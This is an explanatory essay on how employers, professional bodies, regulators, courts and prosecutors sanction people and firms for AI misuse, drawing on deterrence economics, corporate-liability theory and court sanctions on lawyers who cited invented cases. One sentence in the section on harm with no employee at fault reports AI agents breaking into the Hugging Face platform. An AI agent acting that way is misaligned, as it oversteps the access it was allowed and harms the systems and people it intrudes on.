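# Personal sanctions for employees who misuse AI inside organizations

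## What counts as AI misuse at work, and who can be punished for it

AI misuse at work means using, altering or releasing an AI system in breach of the law, a professional duty or the employer's rules. It may be deliberate, reckless or careless. It happens in two sorts of workplace. Frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the most capable general-purpose models, and their staff can misuse a model before the public has access to it. Deploying institutions, such as hospitals, law firms, banks and police forces, use AI models they did not build.

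When AI misuse does harm, the penalty can fall on the person responsible, as dismissal, a fine or prison (an individual sanction). It can also fall on the company or public body (organizational liability), or on both. It is hard to choose a mix that reduces misuse without silencing the people who notice it first, because they often work beside the person responsible and sometimes are that person. An engineer who expects to lose her job over a bad release has a reason to take care beforehand, but also a reason to keep quiet afterwards.

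An employee can break an employer's rules on AI only if the employer has such rules. In July 2024, Ms Wu, who did legal and compliance work at a Chinese insurer, uploaded a table of internal audit problems to an outside AI platform to help her make slides. A month later the insurer dismissed her for a serious breach of information security. A Beijing court ruled the dismissal unlawful (央视新闻, *员工用AI做PPT遭辞退，公司被判赔4.6万元*, 2026). The insurer had never banned outside AI tools or trained its staff to use them, her managers had recommended them, and the rules it relied on covered only deliberate leaks. It also could not show that the table was confidential or that the upload had caused it any loss. Her upload was therefore not misuse, even if the insurer thought it risky. The insurer had to pay her 46,000 yuan.

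### Four kinds of fault

Deliberate abuse, in which the employee knows that what he is doing is wrong, is the simplest case. For example, a bank clerk might clone a customer's voice with the bank's own software and use the clone to approve a transfer to himself. Newsday reported that Dazhon Darien, a former athletics director at a Maryland high school, received a four-month jail sentence after prosecutors accused him of faking a racist and antisemitic recording in his principal's voice. He entered an Alford plea to one misdemeanor count of disrupting school operations, acknowledging the evidence without directly admitting guilt.

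An employee who takes a reckless shortcut does not want to cause harm but knowingly risks it. Suppose a hospital's scan-reading system has a lock that keeps it from reading children's scans because nobody has tested it on children, and a technician with a long queue switches the lock off. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that prosecutors can treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them, which they call willful blindness. Refusing to open the test report would therefore give the technician little protection.

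Someone who relies carelessly on AI output has no such awareness. Suppose a solicitor asks a chatbot for precedents and pastes the list into a court filing without checking it, believing that all the cases exist when two do not. Prosecutors will seldom take an interest in her, but civil courts and professional bodies may. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued a statement on harm from AI. According to the summary in Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, professionals owe the care that competent members of their profession ordinarily show. They can fall short by choosing an unsuitable model, failing to check its output, or not using AI where a competent colleague would have, so what counts as careless will change as the tools improve.

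Repeating a careless mistake after a warning is reckless, because the person now knows the risk. For example, a solicitor is reckless if she repeats a mistake after a judge has reprimanded her for it.

Some of the most serious misuse is a management decision to release or test a system without adequate safeguards. For example, the head of product at an AI company might launch a medical chatbot on the advertised date even though the safety team has told her that a third of its tests have not run. The engineers who carry out the launch follow instructions and break no rule. American prosecutors have struggled with such decisions. Just Security recounts how Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, on the theory that executives knew of the defect and chose to save money rather than fix it. The jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving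 Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers. They charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show, and she pleaded guilty. She was at fault, but she was also the person most directly involved and the easiest to prosecute.

That pattern worries Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), who argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* that blaming individual users draws attention away from the companies that design and sell the systems. They accept that courts have rightly penalized lawyers who cited invented cases. Their evidence for this shift in attention comes from debates about climate change, and we can only guess whether it applies inside a firm or a courtroom. The two prosecutions show that a management decision can be the hardest of the four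 faults to hold anyone responsible for, though two cases do not establish a rule.

### When no employee is at fault

An AI agent can cause harm even when no employee is at fault. For example, a hospital might buy an agent to manage its appointments, test it as carefully as any competent hospital would, and have a nurse supervise it. If the agent then misreads a message and cancels forty operations, no one has intended the harm, taken a known risk or skipped a check. Agents that plan and act by themselves can do damage that no employee ordered, as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

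Rules based on personal fault are hard to apply here. A criminal conviction generally requires a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, and a negligence claim requires a lack of care and a harm that someone should have foreseen. The nurse's case fits neither. Punishing her would also achieve nothing, according to *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal identity of AI agents, because liability does not deter when a human could not practicably have prevented the harm. It may also look unfair. This seems right, since a penalty can only change behavior if the person could have acted differently.

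Employer liability is harder to settle. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) describes an "enterprise responsibility gap", in which a system's act reflects neither company policy nor any employee's intent, so the usual rule that employers answer for their staff is hard to apply. Lawmakers and lawyers have narrowed this gap in two ways.

A California statute known as AB 316, which the law firm Baker Botts dates to January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for state senators, found one defendant who had tried this argument and none who had won with it. That defendant, Air Canada, told a tribunal in British Columbia that its website chatbot, which had wrongly promised a passenger a discount, was a separate legal entity. The tribunal ordered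 the airline to pay C$812.02. Plaintiffs in California must still prove their case, and the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The hospital with the forty canceled operations might well win on foreseeability.

English law may make the hospital liable on another basis. The taskforce thinks nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person and so cannot commit a legal wrong. But some organizations have duties they cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the taskforce's conclusion that an organization with such a duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm, even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI. If judges follow the taskforce's statement, the hospital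 would pay instead of the nurse, but the statement does not bind them, and few cases on AI harm have reached the English courts.

Even when no one on the ward seems to be at fault for an accident, a manager may have caused it by cutting the testing budget or giving the AI agent more access than it needed. Investigators have to rule this out before concluding that no one was to blame.

### Who imposes which sanction

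Five kinds of body can punish a person for AI misuse. They act separately, so someone can lose their job and licence and get a criminal record for the same misuse.

| Who imposes it | Usual sanctions on a person | What it generally takes |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Warning, retraining, loss of bonus, demotion, dismissal | A breach of the contract or of workplace rules |
| Professional body | Reprimand, conditions on practice, suspension, loss of licence | Conduct below the profession's standard |
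| Regulator | Fine, ban from a role or an industry | A breach of a rule that applies to individuals |
| Civil court | Damages | A wrong that caused loss, proved as more likely than not |
| Prosecutor and criminal court | Fine, supervision in the community, prison | A criminal act and usually a guilty state of mind, proved beyond reasonable doubt |

The bodies at the top of the table can act fastest and on the least evidence. Their decisions can also be challenged. A labor arbitration commission overturned Ms Wu's dismissal before her case reached court. A professional body can punish only its own members or licence holders, which include the solicitor but not the head of product.

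The formal sanction is a poor predictor of what a person will lose, which depends on the odds of getting caught, covered in the next section, and on who ultimately pays.

### Who ends up paying

Three arrangements move the cost of a penalty from the person to the organization. The oldest is vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. The UNC School of Government's *Accidents Happen, But Who's Responsible?* illustrates the rule with a garden-center worker who looks at his phone and runs a cart into a customer's leg. The garden center is probably liable because he was on its premises, using its cart and doing its work. The same reasoning would make a law firm liable to a client who loses money because of the careless solicitor's filing.

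An employer is not vicariously liable when an employee acts outside the job. In one North Carolina case, an employee with an errand to run took the employer's car on a six-hour pleasure drive and crashed it. The state's supreme court held that the employer would not be liable if the jury found that he was on business of his own. Malice can have the same effect, as the UK Supreme Court's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020) shows. Andrew Skelton, an employee with a grudge against the supermarket chain, copied payroll data that he handled at work and posted it online. He went to prison for eight years. More than 5,500 of his colleagues sued the company. Debevoise's *UK Supreme Court Rules Employer Not Liable* (2020) explains that they lost on vicarious liability because the leak had too little connection with what the company had authorized him to do.

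Employers tend to pay for harm caused by careless employees but may not have to pay for harm caused by malicious ones, who rarely have the money to compensate anyone. Victims can still sue the employer for its own negligence in hiring or supervision. Vicarious liability depends on the employee's wrong, so a claim that rests on it alone fails if the claim against the employee fails.

Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision, American prosecutors have been able to convict a corporation of a crime that an employee committed within the scope of the job and at least partly for the corporation's benefit.

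Indemnification is the employer's payment of an employee's or executive's legal costs, settlements or fines. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (2023) sets the terms. A corporation may pay if the person acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct served, or did not oppose, the company's interests. In a criminal case, the person must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. A conviction or settlement does not by itself create a presumption of bad faith.

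Suppose patients sue the head of product who launched the medical chatbot early. Her legal fees come to $200,000, and she settles for $300,000. The company pays her lawyers as the bills arrive, on her promise to repay the money if she turns out not to qualify for reimbursement. The directors who are not parties to the suit then vote that she acted in good faith, because she believed that launching on time was good for the company. The company also pays the settlement, so she pays nothing. The bank clerk who stole from a customer could not expect the company to cover these costs.

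The best evidence on how far employers indemnify their employees comes from American policing. In *Police Indemnification*, Schwartz (2014) collected records from 81 law enforcement agencies and found that governments paid about 99.98% of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil rights suits. Her follow-up, *How Governments Pay*, put the total at more than $735 million over six years, so the officers together paid roughly $147,000. They paid almost nothing even where law or policy prohibited indemnification, or where their departments had disciplined or fired them. Private companies may be less generous than cities, but a written ban on indemnification evidently does not guarantee that the employee pays.

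A company usually buys the directors' and officers' insurance that pays claims against the people who run it. Delaware lets a corporation buy this insurance even for liabilities it could not lawfully indemnify. This matters most when shareholders sue an executive on the company's behalf, because the company may then generally reimburse the executive's legal expenses but not the judgment.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their coverage. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes an "absolute" exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 for directors' and officers' policies, among others. The exclusion, as quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Nobody yet knows how many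 insurers will do the same, and some may prefer to charge more instead. For AI-related claims, an executive whose policy contains such a clause depends on the company being willing and able to pay.

A penalty aimed at the company also passes to its shareholders. If a regulator fines the chatbot company $40 million and the company has 80 million shares, the fine costs its owners 50 cents a share. A pension fund with two million shares bears $1 million of it, though its members never heard about the launch. The head of product, who owns 10,000 shares, bears $5,000 and loses nothing more unless the board dismisses her or cuts her pay.

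## How deterrence works on a person and on a firm

Economists measure a threat by its expected sanction, the probability of being caught and punished multiplied by the size of the penalty. Suppose a data scientist at a bank can sell a copy of its fraud-detection model to a rival for $20,000. Ignoring prosecution, his penalty if the bank finds out is dismissal, which would cost him $150,000 in pay before he found another job as good. If the bank catches one seller in twenty, his expected loss is 5% of $150,000, or $7,500. He would come out $12,500 ahead on average, so the threat doesn't deter him. It would deter him only if his chance of being caught were above about 13%, which is $20,000 divided by $150,000.

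The calculation assumes that the employee has no scruples, does not mind risk and knows the odds of being caught. Most people would not sell the model even if they were sure to get away with it. A smaller fine is enough to deter people who dislike risk, according to an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw. The employee's estimate of the odds matters more than the true figure. A bank that catches half of all sellers but never tells its staff will not deter someone who thinks it catches one in twenty.

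### Better odds or a bigger penalty

The bank could stop him by raising its detection rate from 5% to 14%. Leaving detection at 5% and raising the penalty from $150,000 to $420,000 would give the same expected sanction, $21,000, but real offenders do not seem to treat the two changes as equal.

In *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime and punishment, Nagin identifies five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. In a randomized trial with people who owed court fines, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. The threat of longer sentences had much less effect. Californians with two "strikes", who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar offenders with one, but the extra prison years probably cost far more than the crimes they prevented. In Richmond, Virginia, the threat of much longer federal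 sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect on homicide. Two studies looked at young men reaching the age at which adult courts try them. In Florida, offending did not drop detectably at 18. In a national survey, young men rated their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached that age, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less.

Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment, and that lengthening an already long sentence adds little deterrence. One explanation he gives is that much of what an offender loses is informal, such as the approval of family and friends, social standing and work. An arrest can cause these losses whatever the sentence.

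The evidence comes from street crime and may not apply directly to a data scientist. His informal losses are probably larger, because he has a career and a professional reputation, and that would strengthen the case for detection. The importance of swift punishment is less clear. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks speed second, behind likelihood and ahead of severity. Nagin points out that researchers have seldom measured it, and that a person facing prison might sensibly prefer to serve the sentence sooner.

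If these findings carry over to offices, employers are well placed to deter misuse. A bank can see file transfers and chatbot prompts that the police will never see, and it can act on them within days. But the most severe penalty it can usually impose is dismissal.

### When a public penalty adds something

A law that fines or imprisons the employee would make up for that weakness. But the employer already pays for much of the harm its staff do, so it has a reason to control them. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) examines when a public penalty on the employee adds anything to liability on the firm. The answer depends on what the employee has to lose. A firm can dismiss him, withhold his pay or sue him, but it cannot take more than he has. If he could do more harm than that, he has too little reason to take care, even when the firm pays for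 all of it.

Their numerical example fits the hospital technician who is tempted to switch off the lock that stops an untested system from reading children's scans. An accident would do $500,000 of harm. The chance of one in a year is 4% if he is careless and 1% if he is careful. His care therefore prevents $15,000 a year in expected harm and costs him $2,000 in extra effort, so he should take care.

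The hospital is liable for all the harm, and the harshest penalty it can impose on the employee is to withhold his whole year's wage after an accident. He values the effort of being careful at $2,000 a year and will take the job only if it leaves him $30,000 after subtracting that, so the hospital offers $32,323, payable only if there is no accident. If he is careful, he has a 99% chance of being paid, for an expected wage of $32,000, or $30,000 after subtracting his effort. If he is careless, he has a 96% chance, for an expected wage of $31,030, with no effort to subtract. He is therefore $1,030 better off being careless.

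Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can collect money that the hospital cannot, because it can jail people who do not pay. If the state fines the employee $100,000 after an accident, the hospital has to raise his wage to $33,333 to make up for the risk. Being careful is still worth $30,000 to him, but being careless is now worth only $28,000, so he leaves the lock on.

The hospital gains too. The fine lowers its yearly cost per technician, counting wages and expected damages, from $50,000 to $38,000, even though the wage is higher. That cost falls to $37,000 if the court deducts the technician's fine from the hospital's damages. Polinsky and Shavell recommend the deduction because otherwise the hospital pays for part of the harm twice, once in damages and again in the higher wage.

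Few employees own enough for the firm's own discipline to work by itself. Polinsky and Shavell consider an accident that would do $1 million of harm, which a careful employee earning about $50,000 would still have a 1% chance of causing. They calculate that the firm would need to be able to take about $939,000 from the employee. An engineer at a frontier lab with several million dollars in unvested shares might have that much to lose, and a public fine would add little to the threat of canceling the shares. But that threat would still be far too small if the engineer released a model that strangers then used to shut down a city's hospitals.

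Polinsky and Shavell would judge the firm and the employee by different rules. The firm should pay whenever its work does harm, however careful it was, so that the price of its product includes the cost of accidents. The employee should face a penalty only if he was careless. This gives him a stronger incentive to take care, because he avoids the penalty entirely by meeting the standard and risks all of it by falling just short. Threatening prison also costs the state less under this rule, because it seldom has to lock anyone up if employees respond by taking care.

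Deterrence works only as well as courts can tell careful people from careless ones. Polinsky and Shavell accept that an employee who fears a mistaken verdict may take wasteful precautions or avoid useful work. A radiologist might refuse to use a system that finds more cancers than she does, because nobody could blame her for reading the scan herself.

They would also let a firm indemnify its employee, as long as the two together pay for all the harm. The firm would then have to weigh the comfort this gives the employee against the accidents it might cause. Where the employer pays nearly everything, as Schwartz found American governments do for their police officers, damages barely deter the individual. Prison can still deter, because the employer cannot serve the sentence for the employee.

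### Why a company may choose not to look

Deliberate misuse, unlike an accident in the hospital example, often goes unnoticed until somebody looks for it. A company that pays only for the misuse that comes to light therefore has a reason not to look. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) named this problem, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) built a theory of corporate penalties around it.

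Suppose claims handlers at an insurer use a chatbot to invent medical grounds for rejecting claims. There are ten incidents a year, and the regulator discovers one in ten and fines the insurer $5 million for each. The insurer could spend $1 million a year reading the chatbot's logs. This would deter some staff and cut incidents to six a year, but the regulator would discover half of them.

| What the insurer does | Incidents | Detected | Fine per detected case | Cost of monitoring | Expected cost |
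|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not monitor | 10 | 1 | $5 million | None | $5 million |
| Monitors, and the fine stays the same | 6 | 3 | $5 million | $1 million | $16 million |
| Monitors and reports, and the fine falls | 6 | 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $4 million |

Under a fixed fine, monitoring prevents four incidents but more than triples the insurer's costs. A larger fine widens the gap. At $10 million a case, the insurer would expect to pay $10 million if it did nothing and $31 million if it read the logs. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, monitoring cuts the number of wrongs from five to three but raises the chance of detection from one in five to one in two, so the firm's expected fines rise by half, before counting the cost of monitoring. When monitoring increases the number of wrongs detected, no fixed fine, however large, will give a company a financial reason to monitor.

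A company could try to keep what it found to itself, but Arlen and Kraakman doubt that it would succeed, since prosecutors can subpoena its records and employees may talk. They cite the securities firm Princeton Newport, whose trading records and taped phone calls became evidence of its alleged wrongdoing. Prosecutors could use chatbot logs in the same way. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties on a professional firm, like those that put the accounting firm Arthur Andersen out of business, might discourage it from watching its own people. Professional firms would include the law firms that now use chatbots.

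The last row of the table avoids this problem by setting a lower fine for a company that monitors. Suppose each incident does $500,000 of harm. A fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection makes the company pay, on average, for exactly the harm it causes, a formula that goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. With detection at 10%, the fine is $5 million. With detection at 50%, it is $1 million. An insurer that monitors then expects to pay $3 million in fines for six incidents and $1 million for the monitoring, which is less than the $5 million it would expect to pay for ten incidents without monitoring. The reduction has to be large, because the insurer would be better off not monitoring if the fine for a company that monitors were above about $1.33 million.

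Even if the fine is reduced, claims handlers may not believe a promise to monitor, because they cannot see whether anyone reads the logs. If the insurer announces monitoring and staff believe it, incidents drop to six. The insurer could then secretly skip the monitoring and save $1 million. The chance of detection would return to 10%, and the insurer would expect to pay $3 million in fines, less than the $4 million it would expect to pay if it did monitor. Handlers who suspect this will ignore the announcement. Arlen and Kraakman's solution is to penalize the failure to monitor heavily enough that bluffing costs more than monitoring. In this example, the fine for a company that did not monitor would have to rise from $5 million to more than about $6.7 million.

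Arlen and Kraakman describe a composite regime, which combines a high penalty for every company with a large reduction for those that monitor, investigate and report. The reduced penalty should not fall to zero, because the company would then have no reason to take the many precautions that a court could never list, such as not paying claims handlers by the number of claims they reject. American law already contained versions of this regime in 1997. Federal sentencing guidelines had offered lower fines to companies with compliance programs since 1991, and by the end of 1996 at least 18 states gave some legal privilege to companies' environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman thought both were flawed. A privilege keeps an audit out of court even when prosecutors want it as evidence against the employee who broke the law.

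The weak point of Arlen and Kraakman's scheme is that somebody has to decide how much monitoring is enough. If a court sets the standard too low, companies will monitor too little, and if it sets it too high, they will waste money and read far more of their employees' messages than they need to. Arlen and Kraakman think that even a badly defined duty would produce more monitoring than a fixed fine, which may produce none.

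The law's treatment of the company also affects the employee's expected loss. Suppose a claims handler, like the data scientist, stands to gain $20,000 from misuse and lose a job worth $150,000. If the company's reduced fine leads it to raise the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, her expected loss rises from $15,000 to $75,000, well above her gain, even though the penalty is no harsher. The reduced fine may also affect whether she reports her own mistakes.

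### Teams and many hands

So far every example has had one culprit. Suppose instead that the handler shares an account with four teammates, and that when the insurer finds an invented diagnosis it has a one-in-five chance of blaming the right person. Her expected loss falls from $75,000 to $15,000, and misuse is profitable again. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same problem. An employee who might hide his part, or go unidentified within a team, needs a larger penalty to offset his chance of escaping, which widens the gap between the penalty he ought to face and what he owns.

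When a firm cannot tell which member of a team caused a loss, blaming the whole team equally does not solve the problem. Suppose that each of five engineers could run a safety check that costs him $2,000 in effort and saves the team $5,000 in expected losses. If the five share losses equally, an engineer who runs the check saves himself only $1,000, so none of them runs it. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that when members' contributions cannot be told apart, no way of dividing a team's results among its members gives all of them the right incentive. Somebody outside the team has to be able to take away more than the team lost, for example by canceling everyone's full bonus after an accident. That would persuade the engineers to run their checks, but it would also punish four careful people for the carelessness of a fifth and give all five a reason to hide the accident.

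Political theory describes a similar problem, the "problem of many hands", which an essay on AIhub credits to Dennis Thompson. Responsibility in a complex organization tends to spread over so many people that nobody seems to answer for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. A standard illustration is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* discusses the accidents alongside Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability, which are many hands, treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and companies owning software without accepting liability for it.

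*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) updates the four barriers for machine-learning systems. The many hands now often belong to different companies. One firm may train the model behind a hospital's scan reader, another may adjust it and a third may install it, and a failure may come from how their work fits together.

Even when responsibility is this thin, someone can still be blamed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person positioned to absorb the blame when an automated system fails, as the Uber backup driver in Arizona arguably was. This is worse for deterrence than blaming nobody, because the next driver learns that she may be punished for an accident she could do little to prevent, while the people who designed the system learn that they probably won't be punished.

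The number of people involved can also be an excuse for holding none of them responsible. Arlen and Kraakman grant that some accidents may be truly collective, but suspect that many could eventually be traced to a manager, whom the firm would then indemnify. If a lab logs who approved each release and which test results they had, an investigator can distinguish each person's role and more easily find that manager. The lab's willingness to keep this log depends on whether it would mainly increase the lab's own fine.

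### Evidence on corporate wrongdoing

The models make clear predictions, but the evidence on whether penalties deter crime in companies is thin. The most thorough attempt to pool it is *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), for which Simpson, Rorie and colleagues searched 41 databases and other sources for studies of laws, inspections, fines, prosecutions and milder measures such as warning letters. They counted offenses committed for the company's benefit, such as pollution, price fixing and safety violations, and left out those committed mainly for personal gain. The claims handlers' conduct would count if they were saving the insurer money, but the data scientist's sale of his bank's model would not.

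Of 25 average effects, each for a different combination of measure and target, sixteen pointed toward deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Punitive sanctions alone had little effect. For individuals, eleven estimates gave an average correlation of 0.03 between punishment and obeying the law, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.14. For companies the average was 0.08, which could also have been chance.

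Studies that looked at several types of sanction together found a slightly stronger deterrent effect, with an average correlation of about 0.10 for individuals and 0.11 for companies. Both were significant, but correlations of that size account for only roughly 1% of the differences in behavior. Results for regulatory policy, which includes inspections, were contradictory for companies. Eight estimates that compared groups of companies showed a large deterrent effect, while eighteen that correlated the amount of regulation with the amount of offending showed none.

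*What Works* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 80 effects from 58 studies and reached much the same result. Regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, and it did so inconsistently. Combinations of measures consistently deterred both individuals and companies. The paper recommends regular inspections with an educational or cooperative element, backed by a mixture of other measures. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, a published reply, judges these conclusions credible within the considerable limits of the data and gives particular weight to inspections because they lead to detection. This emphasis on detection agrees with Nagin's findings on street crime, though it rests on far fewer good studies.

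These numbers support only cautious conclusions. Most of the studies cannot show that the penalty came before the change in behavior, and some measured what people said they would do in an imaginary situation. Simpson and colleagues found that older and less rigorous studies tended to report stronger deterrence, which suggests that some of the apparent effect comes from poor design. Members of the same team later warned in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) that pooling studies is itself problematic because researchers disagree on what corporate crime is. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades reviews of this kind, has high confidence in Simpson and colleagues, the more pessimistic review, and low confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues.

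None of the pooled studies concerns generative AI, which barely existed when the researchers did their searches. A weak average also does not prove that penalties fail. Most of the studies measured the penalties companies actually faced, and Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders usually run a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm. The expected-sanction formula would predict a small effect when both of its terms are small.

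### Whether AI shifts the blame to the company

The corporate-law scholar Martin Petrin argues in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026) that AI gives the law a further reason to concentrate on companies. Courts have traditionally looked for a person who did wrong and then attributed the wrong to the company. In Britain and Canada, he explains, a company is directly at fault only through its "directing minds", in practice its most senior people, and is otherwise vicariously liable for its staff. If nobody did wrong, the claim against the company fails. As AI systems act more independently, more harm will occur without any identifiable human fault.

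Petrin would ask whether the enterprise as a whole fell below an objective standard of care. American law has some precedents for looking at the company as a whole. Under the doctrine of "collective scienter", some courts have combined what several employees knew and treated the sum as the company's own knowledge. In the case of the medical chatbot that went on sale before its safety tests were finished, an engineer might know that it gives dangerous advice on drug doses, a marketing manager that patients will use it without a doctor, and a lawyer that the warnings are too vague. None of them knows enough to be reckless, but the company does if their knowledge is combined.

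In *Corporate Accountability for AI*, Petrin does not think that the problem is large yet. He says that courts have so far held the companies that develop and use AI responsible for the harm it causes, and that somebody can usually trace the harm to a failure in design, testing, warning or supervision. He sees two narrow gaps, which are harm that nobody could have foreseen despite reasonable care, like the agent that canceled forty operations, and offenses that require an intention or knowledge that no human had. In the long run, though, he expects managers' personal fault to matter little, and the law to judge managers by the systems and safeguards they set up.

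For accidents, this fits the economic models well. The company chooses the model, pays for the testing and decides how much an agent may do by itself, so it can usually do the most to prevent the next accident. Unlike Polinsky and Shavell, Petrin prefers a standard of care to strict liability, so a company that behaved reasonably would pay nothing for the harm that remained. The price of its product would not include that harm, and it would sell somewhat more than it should. But it would lose less by monitoring, since good monitoring would be part of its defense.

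His argument is much weaker for deliberate misuse. When the data scientist sells the model, he is the obvious culprit, and a lawsuit against the bank deters him only if it leads the bank to watch him.

The main objection to relying on company penalties is that companies come to treat them as a cost of doing business. Many economists would answer that penalties should work this way. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jennifer Arlen on the Battle for Our Souls and Deterring Corporate Crime*, Arlen describes the standard view, in which the company pays a fine and it doesn't matter whether the fine is criminal or civil. She disagrees and thinks criminal prosecution of companies is still necessary.

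Much of this dispute is about whether the fine is big enough. Suppose the company makes $30 million by launching the chatbot early, the launch does $40 million of harm, and there is an even chance that the regulator finds out. A $40 million fine would equal the harm, but the company would expect to pay only $20 million and would come out $10 million ahead. The company would expect to lose money on the early launch only if the fine were above $60 million. For the company to pay, on average, for all the harm it does, the fine would have to be $80 million, which is the harm divided by the chance of detection. Some companies could not pay that much. Arlen and Kraakman cite a study of organizations that federal courts convicted from 1984 to 1990, in which 35.7% lacked the money to cover the harm they had done. Most convicted companies in that period were small and closely held, so the figure is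 weak evidence about the largest AI developers, but many of the firms that build products on their models are small too.

Even a fine of the right size may not deter the person who made the decision. An $80 million fine would cost the head of product only $10,000 through her shares. If she gets a $200,000 bonus for launching on time, she will want to launch even if it hurts the company. The board could remove the conflict by tying her bonus to results over several years, and Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that some corporate crimes are more common where pay depends on short-run profits. However, Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, argues that civil liability and pay arrangements have only limited effects on how managers behave, and that managers are prime targets for the law's incentives because they have so much leverage over their staff. Bills that would make named executives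 personally liable follow the same reasoning. Without personal liability, the fine deters the head of product only if the board passes some of it on to her, and she may have moved to another company by the time the regulator imposes it.

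## Dismissals, fines and court sanctions for people who misuse AI

The closest thing to direct evidence on personal sanctions for AI misuse comes from lawyers, whom courts have punished since 2023 for citing cases that a chatbot invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started a public database of such decisions in 2025. It held 2,334 of them by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

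Courts have penalized far fewer lawyers than the number of decisions Charlotin lists. The list includes any decision in which a court discusses AI use at some length and finds, or implies, that someone relied on invented material, and many of those decisions end in a warning. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, puts the number that involve licensed lawyers at more than 800. Most of the others involve people who represented themselves.

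### The duty to check

American judges punished these lawyers under an existing rule. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law supports her arguments. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawsuit against an airline that became the best-known of these cases, Judge Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Lawyers may draft with a chatbot, but they have to check what it produces. The American Bar Association took the same view in its 2024 guidance, and it also expects managing lawyers to set AI policies and supervise their staff. The duty comes with the licence to practise law, and most engineers at frontier labs have no equivalent.

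A judge does not need to establish where fake cases came from to sanction a lawyer for citing them, because the wrong is the failure to check. *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a table of 19 American matters from the legal-data company Vaquill, includes a lawyer who cited three nonexistent cases and denied using AI. A federal appeals court publicly admonished the lawyer without deciding whether the denial was true, since citing invented cases breaks the conduct rules whether or not AI produced them.

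The duty to check a filing also falls on whoever signs it. A Texas judge told a lawyer that she was "pinning my sanctions on your signature", according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney's AI Mistakes* (2025). In a Wyoming lawsuit against Walmart, eight of the nine cases cited in one set of motions did not exist. The lawyer who drafted the motions lost the court's permission to appear in the case and paid $3,000. Two colleagues who signed without reviewing them paid $1,000 each. A court also punished lawyers at an immigration firm who had filed arguments written by unlicensed law graduates without checking the citations.

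A signature solves much of the problem of many hands, because everyone knows in advance who will answer for the document. Blaming the signer is also fairer than blaming whoever was closest to the accident, because the signer could have prevented the error by looking up the cited cases.

### How a judge reaches a sanction

Sanctions proceedings often start when the other side cannot find a citation. The judge then orders the lawyer to produce the cases or explain why the court should not impose sanctions, and the lawyer's response can matter as much as the original mistake. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers listed seven decisions that they could not locate. Steven Schwartz, one of the passenger's lawyers, had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and had relied on its incorrect confirmation. The passenger's lawyers then changed their account of how they had found the cases. Judge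 Castel found bad faith, based on misleading statements and "conscious avoidance", which is close to willful blindness in criminal law. He fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to the six judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

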